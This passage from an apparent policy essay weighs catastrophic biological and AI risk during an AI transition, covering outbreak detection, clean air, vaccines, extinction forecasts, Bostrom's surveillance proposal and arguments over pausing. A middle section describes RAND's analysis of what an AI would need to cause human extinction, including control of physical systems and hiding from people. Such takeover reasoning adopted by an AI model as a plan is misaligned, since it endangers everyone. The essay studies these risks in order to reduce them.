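Doctors often notice a new disease only after many people have caught it. Wastewater can give an earlier warning, because many infected people shed a virus before they see a doctor, or without ever feeling ill. Most routine programmes test wastewater for particular pathogens and would miss an unfamiliar one. *Metagenomic sequencing* instead reads genetic material of every kind in a sample. Software can then look for anything that is rapidly becoming more common, even if nobody knows what it is. This is the most promising way to detect a novel agent, but few places do it routinely, and it is expensive because most of the genetic material in sewage is harmless.

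Air sampling could reveal a release before anyone falls ill. The United States set up BioWatch in 2003 to sample the air in its cities, but it tests for a short list of known agents. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test of existing monitoring and examines why that monitoring failed.

The value of early detection depends on how fast a disease spreads. If each infected person infects R others, and the average time from one infection to the next is T, then early in an outbreak:

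doubling time ≈ T × ln 2 ÷ ln R

With an R of 3 and a T of 6.3 days, infections double about every four days. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case in a city of a million. A system that raises the alarm after one person in 100 has been infected would do so on about day 53. One that needs only one in 1,000 would do so on about day 40. The extra 13 days help only if people can use them to respond effectively.

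### Masks and cleaner air

Masks and clean air can slow any airborne disease from the first day of a response, even before the disease is identified. A well-fitting respirator that meets one of the common standards filters out at least 94 or 95 percent of fine particles, and reusable models can last for months. The difficulty is having enough respirators. In early 2020, American officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year, and the national stockpile held about 1 percent of that.

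Buildings can dilute infectious particles with outdoor air, filter them out or inactivate them with ultraviolet light. A standard model of airborne infection shows how much this helps:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose)

In a well-mixed room, the dose of an airborne pathogen that people inhale is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If they have a 40 percent chance of infection, quadrupling the clean air cuts that to about 12 percent. American engineers published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in buildings in 2023, but few buildings have to meet it. Lamps that emit far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that seems to be safe around people, are promising, but there is still little evidence of how much disease they prevent in ordinary buildings.

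These measures can help even if they are imperfect. In the example with an R of 3, cutting transmission by just over 40 percent would lengthen the doubling time from four days to eight, and cutting it by more than two thirds would make the outbreak shrink. The measures do little against diseases that spread by other routes, and people also infect each other at home, where they seldom wear masks. Even so, the measures deserve more money than they get, because they would work against agents that are not on any screening list and would reduce ordinary flu in the meantime.

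### Vaccines and the race with attackers

A vaccine usually has to match its target, so developers need the agent's genetic sequence before they can start. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes in Portside that AI can help identify a new virus and design a vaccine against it, but she expects physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Moderna's development of its COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 suggests where AI could save time.

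| Stage | Time taken | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Design, once the sequence was public | 2 days | Almost nothing here, but more for difficult targets |
| First batch and start of human trials | 63 days | Some planning and quality checks |
| Early trials and preparation for the large one | 133 days | Choice of dose, paperwork, recruitment |
| Large trial, up to the first results | 112 days | Choice of places where infections are rising |
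| Final analysis and US authorisation | 32 days | Much of the document work |

Design took less than 1 percent of the 342 days, partly because scientists had studied related viruses for years. AI might replace some of that earlier work when a disease is less familiar. It could save more time on drugs, since finding a molecule that works often takes years. But it cannot make the immune system respond faster, and a trial has to wait until enough volunteers have been exposed to the disease. Manufacturing and delivery add further delay. A year after the first authorisations, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

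Attackers also have to do slow physical work, but they can do it in secret over several years. Defenders can start responding only when someone notices the outbreak. Equal help from AI therefore still leaves attackers with a head start, even though defenders have far more money and scientists.

Defenders can make up some of this difference by working before an attack. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to have a vaccine ready for emergency use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. It plans to do this partly with prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, and AI can already help develop them. The prototypes would help most against an altered version of a known virus and least against something truly unfamiliar. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's contribution to solutions deserves at least as much attention as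 the threat.

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late if nothing slows the disease. If infections double every four days, one case becomes about 33 million in that time. If masks and cleaner air stretch the doubling time to eight days, one case becomes about 6,000, and a vaccine could still prevent a disaster.

### Finding out who did it

Investigators can compare an agent's genome with known samples, look for signs of engineering, and combine the results with police work and intelligence. Machine-learning models can often predict which laboratory designed a piece of engineered DNA from that laboratory's design habits. But these models are trained on published work, so they would have little data on a secret programme.

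Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat attribution as a deterrent, because a government that expects exposure has more reason to hold back. But attribution has been slow or disputed in past cases. The FBI needed almost seven years to name its suspect in the anthrax letters case, and American lawmakers were still arguing about the origin of COVID-19 in July 2026, as Nextgov reports. A threat to retaliate is hard to believe if investigators may never establish whether an outbreak was an attack, an accident or natural. Preparedness deters even without attribution, since a country can contain an epidemic without knowing who started it.

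## Whether a transition to advanced AI can survive these risks

No defence stops every attack, so some danger will remain each year until the transition is over. The chance of surviving it depends on how likely a successful attack is in any one year, how many years the transition takes, and how much lasting damage an attack would do.

### Three ways to fail

*Extinction* means nobody is left. *Collapse without recovery* means people survive but never rebuild anything like today's science, trade and government. In a *derailed transition*, civilisation survives an attack, but the reaction to it does the lasting damage. Governments might go to war, impose permanent emergency rule, or drop AI safety work in a rush to get ahead of whoever they blame.

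Derailment requires the least of an attacker. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, cited them at the United Nations while making the case against Iraq. Iraq had not sent the letters, and they were a minor part of the case for war. A government would be under far more pressure if an epidemic killed a million people and a nuclear-armed rival was suspected, with no proof either way.

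A smaller attack could also make people safer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts and superforecasters, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some respondents expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything worse happened. Few people design good laws in a panic, so whether an attack made people safer would probably depend on whether governments already had sensible plans.

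Recovery from a collapse is more likely than it may sound. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, and the population took well over a century to recover, but states, universities and trade survived. If 90 percent of people died today, about 800 million would be left, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. However, modern societies depend on long supply chains that medieval ones did not have, and the knowledge of how to make the weapon would also survive. Nobody has good evidence about whether a global industrial society would recover, because none has collapsed.

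### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In 2025 three RAND researchers studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the study in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside its possible motives.

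"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a 2025 RAND report, concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all 12,000 or so. People are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to kill everyone directly. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

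A nuclear war could kill most people without causing extinction. In 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated in *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Other scientists expect much less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere, so the toll might be far lower.

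The RAND team did consider pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though extremely difficult to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and someone would have to reach them.

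The team therefore thinks an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the intent to do so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to recruit people and hide from others, and the ability to keep going after society had collapsed. The last is especially hard for human attackers. A sect that started a pandemic would also be exposed to it, and its surviving members, without working transport or fuel, would have to hunt down isolated communities, so causing extinction looks harder for people misusing AI than for an AI that could manage without people.

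The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known numerical estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He counts extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as collapse without recovery, as existential catastrophes. Ord says each figure could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction.

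Some critics think even that range is too confident. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the published evidence on engineered pandemics is too thin to support such a high number. Vermeer's team doubted that such forecasts are much use to policymakers. There is no record of past human extinctions to check forecasts against, and if nothing happens this century, a forecaster who said 3 percent and one who said 0.01 percent will both look right.

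A forecasting tournament held in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, shows how wide the disagreement is. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median forecasts for engineered pathogens up to 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of four for catastrophe but by a factor of a hundred for extinction. The superforecasters thought roughly one such catastrophe in 80 would cause human extinction, while the experts thought roughly one in three would. RAND's account of how hard it would be to reach the last survivors fits the superforecasters' ratio better. The expert group was also small, with 14 people at the start and seven at the end. The organisers had recruited some of them because they studied existential risk,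 and people who think that risk is small are less likely to study it.

The same superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, five times their figure for engineered pathogens. AI has changed a lot since then, and this may have changed the biological risk more than the nuclear one. Still, anyone worried about surviving the transition should not treat nuclear war as the lesser concern.

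### From one year's risk to ten

The *hazard rate* is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. To survive a period, a society has to get through every year of it, so the chances multiply:

chance of survival = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Here h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* provides some of the most useful yearly figures. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how various developments in AI would change their answers. The last column below extends their medians over ten years, assuming the risk stays the same each year.

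| Scenario | Chance in 2028 | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards in the last row include closed weights for frontier models, protection against jailbreaks, and laws in the major economies that require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If the experts are right, these measures would remove nearly all the added risk. But the conditions in the last row have not yet been met, because capable open-weight models are already available and the United States has no general screening law.

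There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The experts estimated a higher risk if AI passed a written test than if half of all non-experts could make a virus with its help, although the second would be much more alarming. Most participants had not expected AI to pass the test before 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level in April 2025. Taken literally, the forecast should then have risen to 1.5 percent. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, the median was still 0.3 percent. The most likely explanation is that doing well on the test is a weaker sign of danger than the experts had supposed.

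Forecasts also varied widely around the median. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the annual risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. Over ten years, those two figures amount to about one chance in 2,000 and nearly one in ten.

None of these numbers is a forecast of the end of civilisation. An epidemic that killed 100,000 would kill about one person in 80,000, and COVID-19 killed about 150 times as many in its first two years. The chance of collapse also depends on what share of such epidemics would cause it. If the share were one in 100 (an invented figure), a yearly epidemic risk of 1.5 percent would mean about a 0.15 percent chance of collapse over ten years. If one in three derailed the transition, the chance of derailment over the same period would be about 5 percent. Derailment therefore deserves the most attention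 in the near term, even though it is the least deadly outcome.

Respondents to the 2026 survey estimated the chance of a worse event, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years, whether the cause is misuse, war or AI out of human control. The survey includes a "slow" scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant, and a "rapid" one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

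| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, these medians imply a hazard rate of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and about 0.1 percent a year after that. So the experts expect the danger to fall eventually, but only by half, and only after a couple of decades. People often describe the transition as a short, dangerous passage with safety on the other side. The forecasts look more like a long slope. (They are medians of separate answers, so the yearly rates are only approximate.)

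Risk over a century is also hard to calculate because nobody knows the true yearly rate of catastrophe. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 3 percent. The chance of catastrophe over a hundred years is about 10 percent at the lower rate and 95 percent at the higher one, so the overall chance is the average of the two, about 52 percent. Averaging the yearly rates first gives 1.55 percent, which overstates the risk over the century as 79 percent. Each year without a catastrophe is also some evidence that the lower rate is the true one.

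### If destruction becomes easy

All these forecasts assume that mass killing will stay difficult for most people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if it didn't. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

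"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", by Nick Bostrom, imagines as its main example a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail, since other scientists would make the same discovery. Banning the materials would mean giving up most of modern life, and cities would burn until the state controlled nearly everything people did. In reality, the scarcity of fissile material prevents this, but only by luck, and biological weapons may have no similar barrier.

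Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass death even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

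In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues that the ability to cause a plague and the wish to do so now rarely occur in the same person, because people with the necessary training usually have a career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose. AI could change this, he argues, by giving an unstable person the abilities of a trained virologist.

Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection to his view. Many violent people may not find such indiscriminate weapons appealing, and few would have the patience for months of work. He would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become possible. But he calls this "very flimsy protection", because it takes only one persistent person among millions of users over several years.

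Bostrom regards the truth of his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The phrase "at some point" makes the hypothesis less useful as a guide to policy, because evidence about present technology cannot refute a prediction with no date. The evidence does suggest that biology has not reached that point, since few novices in the Active Site trial completed even harmless substitutes for part of the work. Bostrom also accepts that better protective technology can remove a vulnerability. Clean indoor air offers some protection against a virus, but nothing comparable exists for a nuclear explosion.

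### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom considers milder remedies first and finds most of them too weak for the worst case. One is to reduce the number of people who want mass death. He estimates that halving it would cut the risk by only 5 to 10 percent, because nobody knows whether it would take one willing person, a thousand or a million to devastate civilisation. If each factor of ten is equally likely, halving the number of willing people helps only when the number required lies between the old number and the new one. That gap covers about a third of one factor of ten, out of perhaps three to six.

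He concludes that only two measures would protect against most such technologies: policing good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to bind states. For the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's output.

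A system for detecting attackers would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a catastrophic attack, or about 8,000 people worldwide. If a single success were enough for disaster, the system could miss no more than one attacker in 76,000 to have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all. If it also wrongly flagged one harmless person in 1,000, it would flag eight million innocent people, or about 1,000 for each real attacker.

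The danger of tyranny is worse than the danger of error. Bostrom acknowledges that total surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave roughly a 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten biggest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Anyone who builds total surveillance therefore has to consider how later governments might use it, as well as the present one. It also would not restrain the government that runs it, and the largest biological weapons programme in history belonged to a state.

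A permanent tyranny would also count as failing to survive the transition, so its probability belongs in the same calculation. If universal surveillance cut the chance of a devastating attack this century from 3 percent to 1 percent but raised the chance of inescapable dictatorship by 5 points, it would do more harm than good unless the dictatorship were much less bad than the attack. These numbers are invented, but at today's estimates of the biological risk it is hard to find plausible ones that would justify the surveillance.

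Bostrom's best reply is that if someone published an easy method of mass killing, there might be only days to respond, and nobody can build a reliable surveillance system that quickly. He suggests that states could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused. But a would-be dictator would want to inherit such a system, a danger raised in a passage that Bostrom himself quotes.

His narrower proposals are much easier to accept. They include background checks on staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA so that customers do not need their own machines. He notes that only specialists may be able to use a dangerous technique in its first few years, and vetting that small group could substantially reduce the risk. These measures cover particular activities and would not affect most people. They would not stop a true black ball, but they suit a danger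 that still requires laboratories, supplies and skill.

Amodei is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because even dictators do not want terrorists to start epidemics. An agreement limited to preventing such attacks would need inspectors and common screening rules, but not a world government.

### Faster or slower

If the years of transition are dangerous, there is a case for getting through them quickly, but also for giving defences time to catch up. Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A *state risk* comes from being in a dangerous condition, so it grows with the time spent there, like the risk of nuclear war between hostile powers. A *step risk* comes from taking a particular step, such as switching on a new kind of AI, and going slowly does not add to it. Moving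 quickly therefore reduces state risks, but the care needed to reduce step risks usually takes time.

For small hazard rates, adding them up gives nearly the same answer as multiplying the chances of survival. A fast transition is then safer than a slow one if:

(fast hazard × fast years) + (later hazard × years saved) < slow hazard × slow years

The table compares hypothetical cases over the same 20 years. The slow transition takes the full 20 years, while the fast one takes ten, and the remaining ten years cover whatever condition follows it.

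| Path | First ten years | Next ten years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5% a year | 0.5% a year | 9.5% |
| Fast, slightly riskier, safe afterwards | 0.8% a year | 0.1% a year | 8.6% |
| Fast, much riskier, safe afterwards | 1.5% a year | 0.1% a year | 14.9% |
| Fast, slightly riskier, only as safe afterwards as the slow path | 0.8% a year | 0.5% a year | 12.2% |

If the transition ends in a safe state, the fast path is better as long as its hazard stays below about 0.9 percent a year, which is not quite double the slow path's. If it doesn't, the fast path is worse even if haste adds only a little danger. So people who favour speed have to believe both that haste adds little danger and that advanced AI will make the world much safer than it is now.

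Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell make an economic argument for the second belief in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their model, people spend more on safety as they get richer and have more to lose, so faster growth can lower the total risk even if it raises the risk for a while. The result depends on governments buying that safety in time.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could soon do most of the mental work of research, which could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If risk came only from the inventions themselves, each year would be about ten times as dangerous and the total risk would stay the same. But elections, treaties and vaccine trials would not run ten times as fast, so society would probably handle each invention worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the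 yearly risk of global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years. Optimists and pessimists in the 2026 survey also agreed that faster progress raises risk because it leaves less time to adapt.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly however capable the models are. If so, institutions have more time than MacAskill and Moorhouse think. The argument is good for hospitals and factories but weaker for misuse, because an attacker can use a tool before a whole industry adopts it.

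Delay has a condition of its own. A pause is worth its risk if:

hazard while waiting × years of waiting < reduction in later hazard × years of transition

Suppose the world pauses for three years, at a hazard of 0.3 percent a year, before a ten-year transition that would otherwise carry a hazard of 1.5 percent a year. The pause adds 0.9 points of risk, so it reduces total risk only if it lowers the later hazard by more than 0.09 points a year. If the pause starts only when the hazard has reached 1.5 percent, it adds 4.5 points and must lower the later hazard by more than 0.45 points a year. Experts in the 2025 survey lowered their estimate by 0.85 points when safeguards were included, which is enough in either case.

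But the calculation counts whatever people do during the delay as a benefit of the delay. The pause adds little if governments could pass screening laws without it, and nothing if they would waste the three years, since the danger would be the same afterward. A pause by a few leading companies would also do nothing about the open-weight models already in circulation. If computing power accumulated during the pause, AI development might speed up sharply when it ended. A pause would also harm patients who would have benefited from new medicines, which is part of why Vermeer rejects a shutdown despite taking extinction seriously.

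### Restricting models, building defences or slowing down

| Strategy | How it lowers the risk | What has to be true | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the strongest models | Fewer people have dangerous abilities | Rivals and open models stay behind | A few companies and governments hold too much power |
| Spread defences first | Attacks do less harm | Defences arrive before the attackers | Attack may stay easier than defence |
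| Slow development | More time before the abilities exist | Competitors slow down too, and people use the time | The less careful may take the lead |

Restricting models helps only until open models catch up, which currently takes months. Governments may well restrict them anyway. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after the survey closed, but this was not strictly a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

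The longer restrictions last, the more it matters who controls the restricted models. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a dictator now needs soldiers and officials who might desert him, whereas an army and bureaucracy run by loyal AI would not. Even Amodei lists AI companies among the possible threats, after authoritarian and democratic governments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping AI in few hands creates single points of failure and makes society less resilient. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, notes that different risks of AI misuse often call for remedies that seem to contradict each other. Measures against terrorists tend to strengthen whoever enforces them. The least bad compromise is to restrict only a narrow set of abilities, such as advanced work on pathogens, since withholding those gives a company little political power.

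Building defences first avoids most of this conflict. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for this in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls his approach "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised or democratic acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies such as clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and more secure software, which protect everyone without anyone having to decide who the good people are. Bostrom had proposed a similar principle in 2002, called *differential technological development*, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The order in which technologies arrive matters even if every possible technology is eventually developed.

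The main objection is that biology may favour the attacker whatever anyone does. Amodei expects little from defence for now, because a disease can spread faster than people can organise a response. Bostrom says the principle offers no solution if destruction still has the advantage once technology is fully developed. The objection is fair for vaccines, but it applies less to clean air and respirators, which are held back by a lack of money and patience rather than by biology.

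In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested supplementing defence by preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. This would need a degree of international control over computer chips that is in tension with decentralisation.

Amodei rules out stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, because other companies would continue if one stopped, and authoritarian states would continue if every democracy stopped. He thinks democracies could slow down slightly by denying authoritarian states advanced chips and the machines that make them, then using the resulting lead to develop AI more carefully. He also warns that an overreaction to biological terrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

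Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about chips but objects to almost everything else in this part of Amodei's essay. He thinks Amodei caricatures people more worried than he is, commits his company to racing, and then treats the race as a reason nobody can do much. Amodei has an interest in that conclusion because he runs one of the companies that would have to slow down. But his argument about rivals doesn't depend on who makes it, and a critic who wants a longer pause still has to explain how to get China to join.

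The weaker point in Amodei's plan is the size of the lead. In January 2026 he estimated that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, but Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones. The lead in chips has evidently not produced an equal lead in models, perhaps because Chinese companies learn from the leading companies' published methods and their models' answers. Three months is too short for measures as slow as ventilation standards or an inspection treaty. Unless the gap widens, a longer slowdown would require China's agreement, though countries can start on the defences without it.
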